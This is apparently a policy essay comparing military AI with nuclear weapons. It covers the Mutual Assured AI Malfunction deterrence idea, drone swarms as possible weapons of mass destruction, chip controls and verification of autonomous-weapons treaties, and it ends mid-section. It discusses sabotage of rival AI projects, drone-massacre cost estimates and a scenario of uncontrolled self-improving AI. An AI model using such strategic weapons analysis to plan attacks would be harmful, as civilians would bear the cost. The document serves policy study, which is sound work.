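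The term "arms race" fits parts of military AI reasonably well, especially drones and the software and countermeasures around them. It fits less well when a military uses AI to schedule repairs, and hardly at all when a bank uses AI to detect fraud. The label can do harm if it persuades officials that they have no time to test a weapon because a rival will skip testing.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

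*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) tries to adapt nuclear deterrence to AI itself. It is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, rather than drones. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the situation in which any nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation. If a state tries to build superintelligence before anyone else, its rivals have a reason to stop it. If the state loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it might gain weapons that leave its rivals at its mercy. The rivals could start with spying and covert operations that degrade the model's training, move on to open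 cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. According to the theory, no state would make the attempt, because it would expect this response.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They also use it to argue against the "Manhattan Project" for AI that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended. They argue that satellites could easily spot a huge compound in the American desert, and that China would try to stop the project before it succeeded.

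The resemblance to MAD is weaker than the name suggests.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | A nuclear attack | A bid for superintelligence |
| When the other side acts | After the attack | Before the bid succeeds |
| What it does | Destroys the attacker's society | Disables or delays a project |
| What makes the threat credible | Weapons that survive a first strike | Data centres that stay vulnerable |
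| How anyone knows the line is near | Launches and explosions | Spying and informed guesses |
| If the threat fails to deter | Both countries may be ruined | The project may recover, or the dispute may become a war |

Under MAD, a country retaliates after an attack, whereas MAIM requires it to act before its rival succeeds. That makes MAIM more like a preventive strike on a nuclear programme than like Cold War deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

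*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cases in which states sabotaged another country's nuclear programme: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that sabotage is possible, but none involved two nuclear powers holding back because each feared sabotage by the other. Sabotage can also delay a programme only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, and Iran replaced them.

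Hiding nuclear missiles better makes MAD more stable because a rival has less to gain from striking first, but protecting data centres better weakens MAIM because a rival can no longer stop a dangerous project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that MAIM could slow AI development on both sides. But it warns that if the leading projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

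Under Schelling's formula, sabotaging a rival's project is worthwhile when q is greater than F/S, where q is the chance that the project will succeed if nobody stops it, F is the harm the saboteur expects from sabotage, and S is the harm it expects from the rival's success. If F is 5 for a cyberattack and S is 100, the threshold is 5%. If only missiles would work, and the risk of war raises F to 40, the threshold is 40%. These figures assume that sabotage always works. If it works half the time, the thresholds double to 10% and 80%. A state whose data centres were safe from hackers could therefore take its project much further before a rival had good reason to attack, but the attack would be far more dangerous.

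Hendrycks and colleagues also call for strong information security, to keep terrorists and small hostile states from stealing advanced models. This complicates their case for deterrence by sabotage, because the same security could keep out saboteurs. They could reply that defences good enough to stop a criminal gang may not stop a great power, and that a data centre can be physically attacked however secure its software is. That may be true for now, but great powers would have to remain able to get past defences that stop weaker attackers.

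To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states say clearly how they would respond to each kind of provocation and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They treat physical attacks as a last resort. These measures would help, but a missile strike on American or Chinese soil would be an act of war wherever it landed. Seth Baum and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, had earlier suggested the reverse, in which states deter attacks on their essential AI infrastructure by threatening to retaliate. Strengthening the credibility of that threat would make MAIM less credible.

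### Would anyone see the threshold coming?

For MAIM to work, states need some idea of when a rival is close to superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that stability would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and the ability to sabotage them. Iskander Rehman, in a Modern War Institute article, doubts that either side would have enough visibility. Paper filters caught fallout from the first Soviet nuclear test, but there is unlikely to be an equivalent for the first superintelligence. Even with the radioactive samples, some senior American officials did not want to believe that their nuclear monopoly had ended.

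Satellite images can show a data centre's size and help analysts estimate its power use, but they can't show whether its computers are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A data centre's size is also an imperfect guide to how capable its models are. Rehman cites the surprise in the United States when the Chinese company DeepSeek built strong models at low cost. People might also take a while to agree that a system was superintelligent, particularly if it did not resemble human intelligence.

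Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about a danger that would also leave little time to react. They imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times, so that each generation of AI designs the next without human help. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. If a rival took two months to notice, confirm its suspicions and act, the project would make as much progress in that time as it would have made in 20 months at the old pace.

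A rival could also make the opposite mistake and attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence. The formula assumes that q is known, but here a government would have to estimate it from incomplete intelligence and from experts who disagree about how fast AI will advance. It might wait too long out of caution, or attack an ordinary commercial data centre out of fear.

Uncertainty might also restrain both sides, because a state that did not know what its rival would tolerate might act more cautiously. Rehman similarly argues that doubt about the nuclear balance could discourage a first strike but also encourage arms racing and more aggressive spying. Doubt about AI could also lead a government to hurry, hoping to finish before anyone was sure enough to stop it.

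Governments could reduce the guesswork by choosing a line they can observe, such as a limit on the number of advanced chips at one site. Hendrycks and colleagues favour more transparency about data centres, which would make such a limit easier to check. But an observable line would match the danger only loosely. A project might cross it while training a harmless model, or use better algorithms to train a dangerous one without crossing it.

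## Are AI weapons as destructive as nuclear weapons, and as hard to obtain?

No AI weapon in use today is nearly as destructive as a nuclear weapon, and most are far easier to obtain. Some AI researchers think AI weapons could become as destructive, because a few people could launch enormous numbers of small drones if the drones needed no pilots. However, hundreds of thousands of drones may be very hard to obtain, even if almost anyone can get one.

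### The 2015 open letter

In July 2015 the AI researchers Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Toby Walsh presented an open letter on autonomous weapons at a conference in Buenos Aires. Max Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had already signed it. The total number of signatures has since passed 34,000. Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, helped organise the letter.

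The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) cites the view that autonomous weapons will change war as profoundly as gunpowder and the atomic bomb did. But it predicts that they will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no costly or rare raw materials. It also predicts that every significant military power will mass-produce them, and that terrorists, dictators and warlords will eventually get hold of them.

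The signatories compared AI weapons to nuclear weapons when describing their importance, but rejected the comparison when explaining who would have them. These positions are consistent, since gunpowder also transformed war and spread almost everywhere. Kalashnikovs have killed so many people because tens of millions of them exist, though each rifle kills few. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but a single bomb can kill a hundred thousand people. AI weapons would be most dangerous if they were as destructive as nuclear bombs and as common as rifles.

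Eleven years later, cheap attack drones have spread much as the signatories expected, but people still choose the targets for most of them.

### The argument from labour

In 2017 Russell and the institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones find people by face recognition and kill them with a small explosive charge. Russell argues that such drones would be weapons of mass destruction mainly because they don't need human pilots. Flying tens of thousands of remotely piloted drones at once would require a huge number of pilots. In an interview with Lucien Crowder (2017), he compared autonomous weapons with Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees. He accepted that an attacker with only a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots.

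CSIS reported that drone crews in Ukraine need three to six people per drone. At that rate, an army would need 30,000 to 60,000 people to fly 10,000 drones at once. Autonomy would remove the pilots and most of the people watching sensors. If people still had to arm each drone by hand, and each drone took five minutes, just over 100 people could arm all 10,000 in an eight-hour shift. Even with drivers and guards, the attack would need hundreds of people instead of tens of thousands.

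But an army that is in no hurry already needs far fewer people. If each crew flies ten missions a day, 100 crews, or 300 to 600 people, can launch 10,000 drones in ten days. Autonomy adds the ability to make them all arrive together, before people can take shelter or the defenders can move their guns.

In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology), Russell imagines a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, and a shipping container that holds a million of them. A million would just about fit in a 40-foot container, which holds about 67 cubic metres and so leaves each drone a cube of space four centimetres across. A drone that small would have a tiny battery, so somebody would have to park the container close to the victims.

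Russell's million drones would carry only three tonnes of explosive in total, or three grams each. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) puts the bomb's death toll at roughly 90,000 to 146,000 people, which works out at the equivalent of 100 kilograms or more of TNT per death. The drones could kill with so little explosive because each would find its own victim. Their destructiveness would depend on good aim, so anything that spoiled the aim would remove it. Even a closed door, which gave little protection in Hiroshima, would stop most of them.

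### Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Kallenborn, an analyst of drones and terrorism, wrote his study for a US Air Force research centre. The US government alone had 20 definitions of a weapon of mass destruction, so he asked why people distinguish such weapons from conventional ones instead of choosing a definition. He then applied the answers to drone swarms, groups of drones that share information and adjust to one another by themselves.

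He thinks drone swarms qualify as weapons of mass destruction by the scale of harm, because an attacker can keep adding drones until the deaths pass any threshold, though he accepts that swarms are less lethal than the traditional ones. They do not qualify by the way they kill, because they use ordinary bullets and explosives rather than disease, poison or radiation. On moral grounds, he would include only fully autonomous armed swarms, because their software cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians.

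His argument about scale would also apply to rifles, since an attacker with enough of them could pass any threshold. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) compares the scaling of autonomous weapons with the growth of nuclear bombs from tons to megatons of explosive power. But a megaton bomb is still one bomb on one missile, whereas a thousand times as many drones need a thousand times as many motors and batteries. Scale distinguishes swarms from rifles only if a few people can use all the drones, so the argument again depends on how much labour an attack takes. The Future of Life Institute's *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* relies on this directly, counting a weapon as one of mass destruction if a single person can use it to kill many people with very little support.

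Kallenborn expected the software that coordinates a swarm to be the main limit on its size. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he cited Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 two years later. However, drones in light shows usually follow paths that engineers plan in advance, which by Kallenborn's definition makes them "drones en masse" and not a swarm. An attacker might not need a swarm if each drone could find a target on its own.

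Kallenborn's moral argument also conflicts with Russell's. Kallenborn objects that a swarm would choose its victims badly, while Russell fears that it could choose them too well, for instance by killing all the males between 12 and 60 in a city. Both could be right, because software that can estimate someone's age may still mistake a rake for a rifle in bad light. But better software would weaken Kallenborn's objection and strengthen Russell's. Kallenborn also relied partly on a 2012 forecast that even a limited ability to distinguish targets in narrow circumstances might take 50 years to develop, which now looks far too pessimistic.

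### Scharre's reply and the evidence since

Paul Scharre criticised the film *Slaughterbots* in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He agreed that engineers could build such drones, but thought the rest of the story ranged from questionable to fanciful. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes his list of the film's assumptions: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence will work, that governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can organise huge coordinated attacks. He wrote that chicken wire could defeat the drones.

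*The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes a published answer from Russell and colleagues, who called it an "inescapable logical consequence of autonomy" that a few people could launch essentially unlimited numbers of weapons. They also pointed out that a manufacturer was already mass-producing the Switchblade, an anti-personnel drone with a 60-centimetre wingspan. Russell had told Crowder that he knew of no defence that worked against a large swarm. The US Navy's laser could shoot down one fairly large drone at a time, and a defensive swarm would have to be waiting almost everywhere an attacker might strike.

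The claim about logic is too strong. Autonomy removes the pilots, but somebody still has to build, store, charge, transport and launch the drones. The Switchblade shows that governments will buy small lethal drones in bulk, but it doesn't refute Scharre, who doubted that governments would use them as weapons of mass destruction.

The war in Ukraine has given both sides of the debate some support. Both armies hang nets over roads to catch drones, which is close to what Scharre had in mind, and Choussat (2026) says that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets. Yet drones cause most of Russia's casualties, so a defence that stops three in four still leaves soldiers in great danger. Choussat expects fewer drones to be lost in future, because defences have driven armies to build more autonomous ones. Defenders can use autonomy as well, and *Swords and Shields* notes that the threat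 of swarms is already leading to better air defences.

The Future of Life Institute's estimate of what a drone massacre would cost depends heavily on how many drones fail. The institute assumes that each drone costs $100 and that half of them kill someone, then doubles the total to pay for delivery. At the resulting $400 per death, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. A nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so the drones look competitive. If only a quarter of them kill someone, the same attack needs 400,000 drones and costs $80 million. If people stay indoors and only one drone in a hundred succeeds, it needs ten million drones and costs $2 billion.

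### One warhead and 10,000 drones

The table compares one nuclear warhead with 10,000 drones that each carry 1.4 kilograms of explosive, about as much as Russell says the Turkish Kargu-2 can carry. The estimate of deaths from the warhead comes from the Future of Life Institute.

| | One 100-kiloton warhead | 10,000 small attack drones |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive energy | 100,000 tonnes of TNT | About 14 tonnes |
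| Deaths | About 200,000 in central San Francisco | 10,000 if each drone kills one person |
| Speed | Blast and heat within seconds | Minutes to hours while the drones search |
| After the attack | Fires, and fallout that can harm people for years | Unexploded drones, but no radiation |
| Defences | A few expensive missile interceptors | Guns, jammers, nets and walls |

The difference in defences may matter even more than the difference in explosive energy. If defences stop 90% of an attack by 10,000 drones, 1,000 get through, which is terrible but probably no worse than a bad month of ordinary war. At the same rate, ten of 100 nuclear warheads get through and can destroy ten cities. Kallenborn himself concludes that swarms would be a poor strategic deterrent because many kinds of defence could work against them.

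In a talk described in START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, Kallenborn compared drone swarms with chemical weapons and potentially with low-yield nuclear weapons. The nuclear comparison is defensible for the smallest nuclear weapons, which yielded the equivalent of about 20 tons of TNT. An attacker could also load the drones with a chemical agent, but then much of the killing power would come from the chemical.

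Swarms could still kill more people than nuclear weapons in the long run, because governments might be much more willing to use them. A swarm would leave buildings standing and the land habitable. The institute also argues that an attacker who can select particular people will find it easier to justify killing them. Similarly, rifles have killed far more people than nuclear bombs have, because armies use rifles all the time.

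### What makes nuclear weapons different?

The open letter's signatories expected autonomous weapons to spread because they require no rare materials. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, make a fuller case against the nuclear comparison. They argue that AI has much wider uses than nuclear technology, that it requires no input that others can be prevented from getting, and that its strategic value grows gradually rather than coming all at once with possession.

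Nuclear technology matters to world politics mainly because of weapons, and nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. AI has uses in almost every industry, most of them unrelated to war. Klyman and Piliero add that a country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so there is a fairly clear line between peaceful and military nuclear work. There is no such line in software, since an engineer can take a model that finds tractors in farm photographs and retrain it to find howitzers.

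This makes the software hard to restrict, but not necessarily the finished weapon. The Harpy has no civilian use, and Israel can refuse to export it just as it can refuse to export a missile. A drone that uses AI to hunt people is a weapon, even though Horowitz and Kahn are right that AI itself is not.

They argue that even one crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, and cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Countries don't launch such strikes to stop another country from getting its first image-recognition model. They accept that superintelligence might give its creator a sudden and lasting advantage, but consider the concept ambiguous and unproven.

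The contrast is real but less sharp than they suggest. A nuclear arsenal also gains value by degrees after the first weapon. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, but took another decade or so to develop missiles that could threaten the American mainland. AI weapons can have thresholds too. If a ship can shoot down 50 drones in one attack, an enemy must send more than 50 to score a hit. But this threshold varies from ship to ship and rises when a ship gets another gun. Governments trying to limit the spread of AI weapons therefore have no single event, like a first nuclear test, to focus on preventing.

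### Do advanced chips resemble enriched uranium?

Horowitz and Kahn's strongest argument is that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, although they accept that computing power comes closest.

Supporters of compute governance (controlling access to computing power) think computing power is similar enough to uranium for such controls to work. Hatz describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe called "Chips for Peace", in which participating countries would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that stayed out. The idea is worth taking seriously because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. In that respect, chips are easier to control than uranium, which about a dozen countries have learned to enrich.

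Chips are harder to control in other ways. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors have to detect small losses. Chip companies ship millions of processors to ordinary businesses, and Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China. They also expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually, partly because export controls give them a reason to. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the chips they already have.

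The comparison is weaker still because AI models are easy to copy. Each additional uranium bomb needs more enriched uranium. Training a large model takes a great many chips, but anyone with the finished model's file can copy it for almost nothing and run it on far fewer chips. Thieves who stole the file once could therefore supply every country that had the chips to run it.

Often nobody has to steal the file, because developers of open-weight models publish the trained settings for anyone to download. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The models that companies have not released are probably further ahead.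 Still, an army that can wait half a year can have most of the capabilities that the leading companies sell, without their permission.

Governments are still trying to control access to AI. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers. The exemption is sensible, because a government cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. China could use the controls to hold back a future model, but not one already released, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

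Data centre chips also matter much less on the battlefield. Ukrainian military intelligence reported that Russia's V2U drone carries a Chinese-made minicomputer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module that companies sell for robots and cameras. Russia got the modules despite heavy sanctions. A ban strict enough to stop this would have to cover hardware that factories and hobbyists use.

Small drones may have a better chokepoint in their motors, magnets and batteries, most of which come from China. China has restricted exports of some drone parts since 2023, yet Russia and Ukraine have kept building drones in enormous numbers. A stricter Chinese ban could hurt either country badly for a while. But motors and batteries are old technology, and other countries could learn to make enough of them much sooner than they could the most advanced chips.

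### One drone or 100,000

Armed groups have used drones for years. Kallenborn notes that Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month of the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul. In January 2018 rebels in Syria sent 13 drones made of plywood and tape against two Russian bases. Russia said it had stopped them all, but a group that claimed responsibility said it had destroyed an expensive missile launcher. Kallenborn could not confirm either account. These drones needed no machine learning because, according to War on the Rocks, they followed satellite navigation to targets the rebels had set beforehand.

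There is much less public evidence that armed groups use AI on their drones, but they probably could. Scharre conceded in his reply to the film that nothing can keep the technology for crude autonomous drones away from terrorists, and the signatories of the open letter agree.

They disagree about numbers. The institute estimates that killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones, even under favourable assumptions. Kallenborn notes in *Swarming Drones* that sustaining drone swarms takes a strong industrial base. Ukraine can use drones in such numbers because it has a wartime industry and a great deal of foreign money. A terrorist group could perhaps buy 50 drones and kill many people with them but, as Russell told Crowder, it would gain little from making so few drones autonomous.

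The letter's fears are more plausible separately than together. Terrorists can get autonomous drones, but probably not enough of them for mass destruction. A large country could build enough, but it is not the kind of owner people think of when these weapons are compared to Kalashnikovs.

Theft could give a group large numbers of AI weapons without the industry needed to make them. If a state built and stored a million small anti-personnel drones, the group would only have to capture one warehouse. Scharre thought that governments could keep such weapons secure, but Islamic State captured large quantities of the Iraqi army's American-made equipment in 2014. The best way to prevent such a theft would be not to build the stockpile.

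### The comparison with electricity

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI to electricity in *Engines of Power* (2023). They argue that theories of military innovation focus on narrow inventions, such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers, and neglect general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. From the history of electricity, they conclude that such technologies change armed forces broadly but slowly. Much of the benefit comes indirectly, through a more productive economy, and armed forces gain most when their country has a strong civilian industry in the technology.

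Electricity gave armies telegraphs, searchlights, radios, radar and better factories over most of a century, rather than one decisive weapon. A country that was slow to build power stations did not lose its independence the next year, but it would have found it much harder to fight a modern war forty years later.

If military AI resembles nuclear weapons, only a few countries will have it, the first to get it will keep a large advantage for years, and suppliers will be able to deny it to others. If it resembles electricity, many countries will have it, and the best armies will be those with enough engineers, data and training to use it well. On most of these points, the evidence so far supports the comparison with electricity. Russia began copying Ukraine's Delta software during the war, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

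Small attack drones, though, spread in Ukraine faster than the history of electricity would suggest. One explanation is that they relied on cameras, batteries and processors that consumer electronics companies had already spent years making small and cheap. Ding and Dafoe could fairly say this supports their point about civilian industry.

The comparison with electricity is also little help to anyone worried about a particular weapon. Nobody has tried to ban electricity in war, but governments have restricted individual weapons that depend on it, including blinding lasers. Someone could accept everything Ding and Dafoe say about AI and still want to prohibit small drones that find and attack people.

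### Companies and governments

Governments controlled nuclear weapons from the beginning. A 1946 American law made the government the sole owner of the country's fissile material. As Iskander Rehman writes for the Modern War Institute, the American and Soviet governments both made their bomb scientists work in isolation. By contrast, Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023, and only two by governments.

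Private companies also did much of the work on the atomic bomb. DuPont, for example, built and ran the reactors that made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, but it could supply plutonium only to the US government. AI companies need as many customers as they can get, so they have a commercial reason to spread their models. Horowitz and Kahn think this makes the spread even harder to prevent.

Governments may also want AI to spread. Rehman notes that the Trump administration supports open-weight models because it wants the rest of the world to adopt American AI instead of Chinese AI. In 1953 President Eisenhower similarly launched Atoms for Peace, which offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology, partly to compete with the Soviet Union for influence. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the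 United States. India took more than a decade to get from the reactor to the test, whereas a country can start adapting an open-weight model for a weapon the day it downloads it.

Private ownership weakens government control less when the product is a complete weapon. Companies build the Switchblade and the Altius, but they sell them mainly to governments and need a licence to export them. A government can refuse the licence or decline to buy the weapon. It has much less control over a vision model that a company trained for delivery robots and published for anyone to use.

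## Can autonomous weapons be limited by agreement, as nuclear weapons were?

Governments could probably agree on rules for using autonomous weapons, but checking compliance would be much harder than it was with nuclear missiles. Inspectors can count missiles and weigh uranium, whereas one line of software may determine whether a drone needs a person's permission to fire. In Geneva in November 2026, governments gave themselves two more years to write an international instrument on autonomous weapons. They have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

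### How nuclear limits worked and where they failed

The first attempt to limit nuclear weapons by agreement, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed completely. It would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control and stopped countries from using a UN veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Either order would have required one side to trust the other for years. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who also blame secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics.

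The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which countries began signing in 1968, required much less. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, though they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised not to build any and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

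In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and partly because of alliances and American pressure. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but violated it and then left. In the 1980s Iraq did some of its secret weapons work at a site that inspectors regularly visited. They missed it because they checked only the material Iraq had declared.

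The United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals by counting what satellites could photograph. A 1972 agreement froze the number of missile silos and submarine launch tubes. It did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, so both countries fitted several to one missile, and the number of American strategic warheads more than doubled during the 1970s.

Later treaties sent inspectors to the bases. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of land-based missiles, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

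The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty collapsed even though it had provided for good inspections. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of testing a missile with a range the treaty banned, which Russia denied. Since New START expired, no treaty has limited the two largest nuclear arsenals.

While these treaties lasted, they worked partly because cheating was slow. A country that secretly started building missiles needed months or years to make enough to matter, which gave its rival time to find out and respond.

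### Maas's three lessons

In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas drew three lessons from nuclear arms control.

One argument for limits by agreement is that norms can slow the spread of a weapon if governments build them into institutions. So far, this has not worked well for autonomous weapons. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, according to Horowitz, but it is not binding. Russia and Ukraine have added autonomous features to their drones as fast as they could get them working.

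Maas also argued that organised groups of experts can get arms control started, as American and Soviet scientists did during the Cold War. AI researchers' 2015 open letter helped make autonomous weapons a subject for diplomats, but eleven years later there is no treaty. Many leading AI experts now work for companies that sell to armed forces, which may make it harder for them to organise against military uses of AI.

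His remaining lesson was that many military AI systems will be prone to "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex, tightly connected systems produce even when everyone does their job. Maas concluded that assurances of "meaningful human control" would be largely inadequate. This warning has held up best. The Patriot crews of 2003 had the authority to hold fire and still shot down friendly aircraft. Yet governments have found human control the easiest thing to agree on.

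### Two identical drones

Suppose an inspector is examining two attack drones with the same motors, camera, processor and explosive. Both can recognise a tank. The only difference is a software setting that requires the operator's consent before one of them attacks.

Weighing or X-raying the drones would not help. The army would probably refuse to let the inspector read the software, because an enemy who knew how the drone recognises tanks could learn to hide them. Even if the army agreed and the inspector confirmed that drone A requires consent, a technician could load drone B's software onto it an hour after the inspector left.

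Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check, while researchers cannot yet explain the inside of an AI model well enough to give equally conclusive evidence. Even a perfect explanation would describe only the software installed on the day of the inspection, and an update could change that software afterward. The SS-20 missile was an easier problem for inspectors because an update could not change its warheads.

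Random checks don't solve this either. If 1% of a large stock of missiles breaks the rules, an inspector who examines 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But an army with 100,000 drones could pass the same check and convert them all to autonomous weapons by the next day. A treaty that relied on inspecting stockpiles would therefore give almost no warning.

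### Records, limits and locks

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that armies keep a record of every engagement, including what the operator saw and did. Each army would keep the record secret but give a treaty organisation its hash, a short code computed from the record that changes if anyone alters it. After a suspicious strike, the army could show investigators the record, and they could check that it matched the hash.

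An army could leave strikes that broke the rules out of its records. But the side it attacked would know roughly when and where each strike landed, and could demand the matching record. If the army often could not produce one, that would be evidence against it, although it could blame lost data. A record would also show only that somebody pressed a button, not whether that person really decided to strike. Including how long the person looked at the target and what else was on the screen would help to answer that question, but armies might resist keeping these details for that reason.

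Another approach is to limit what autonomous weapons may attack, where and for how long. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. It would restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Unlike a warship, a civilian bus can stop being a lawful target within hours. It may be one while it carries soldiers in the morning, but by the afternoon it may be carrying only civilians.

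Some of these limits leave physical evidence. A drone whose only sensor is a radar receiver cannot hunt people, and a drone with a three-gram explosive charge is not much use against a tank. Battery size limits how long a drone can search. Investigators can also examine what a drone hit. But a drone with a camera and a medium-sized warhead could attack a truck or a person, and its permitted search area is a setting that a technician can change.

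Engineers could also design the hardware to require human consent. American nuclear weapons have permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming the weapon without a code. Hatz mentions Jeffrey Ding's discussion of an equivalent for AI. On a drone, a sealed circuit could keep the explosive disarmed until it received a coded message from the operator. Inspectors would examine the circuit and its seal without needing to read the targeting software.

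Removing the circuit would take only a little longer than changing a setting. If it took ten minutes per drone, 500 technicians could convert 100,000 drones in just over four eight-hour shifts. The lock would also make the drone useless under heavy jamming, and jamming is the main reason many armies want autonomy. The army could also have a computer send the coded message, since the lock would check only that the message was genuine, not that a person had chosen to send it.

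Together these measures would make cheating riskier, especially in a long war that leaves a lot of wreckage to examine. They would be much less useful in peacetime, when governments want to know what a rival's drones would do on the first day of a war.

### Checking a training run

Mauricio Baker is more optimistic about verification in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He argues that, with enough preparation, governments could make the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements no harder than those they handled in nuclear arms control. They would need secure and affordable ways to check what chips have been doing without exposing private data. They would also need to set up an incomplete inspection system early, so they could close the gaps quickly once they had the political will.

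Baker mainly discusses AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. Such a project needs large buildings and a lot of electricity, and runs for weeks or months. The drone's vision model may need only one computer to train and a cheap module to run.

| | Long-range missiles | A large training run | A drone's need for consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can check | Silos, missiles and warheads | Chips, power use and computing records | Mostly a software setting |
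| Where they would look | Known bases and factories | Large data centres | Any unit with drones |
| Time needed to break the rules | Months or years | Weeks or months | Minutes |
| Secrets at risk | Warhead design | Models and training methods | How the drone recognises targets |

Baker's argument therefore supports a treaty on the most advanced AI much more than one on autonomous weapons. A data centre treaty might eventually restrict the general models that help military staff choose targets, but only if the parties could verify both how companies trained the models and how armies used them.

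In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth reviewed past attempts to limit weapons and concluded that success depends on whether countries want the limit and whether it is feasible. Countries weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, including whether it kills indiscriminately or upsets the political order. Feasibility depends on whether there is a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, whether countries can comply and verify that others do, and how many countries have to take part.

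A ban on all autonomous weapons does badly on nearly all of these criteria. Navies value their automatic guns, governments disagree about definitions, and dozens of countries can build drones. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people has better prospects, because these weapons seem more horrible and it is clearer what would be banned. Countries could still give up a large military advantage by accepting it, since infantry make up much of any army, and it would still be hard to verify.

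### Would an atomic energy agency for AI help?

Sam Altman and António Guterres have both proposed an AI agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's best-known job, inspecting nuclear facilities, is the hardest to copy.

IAEA inspectors check nuclear plants with a calculation much like a shop's stocktaking:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = missing material

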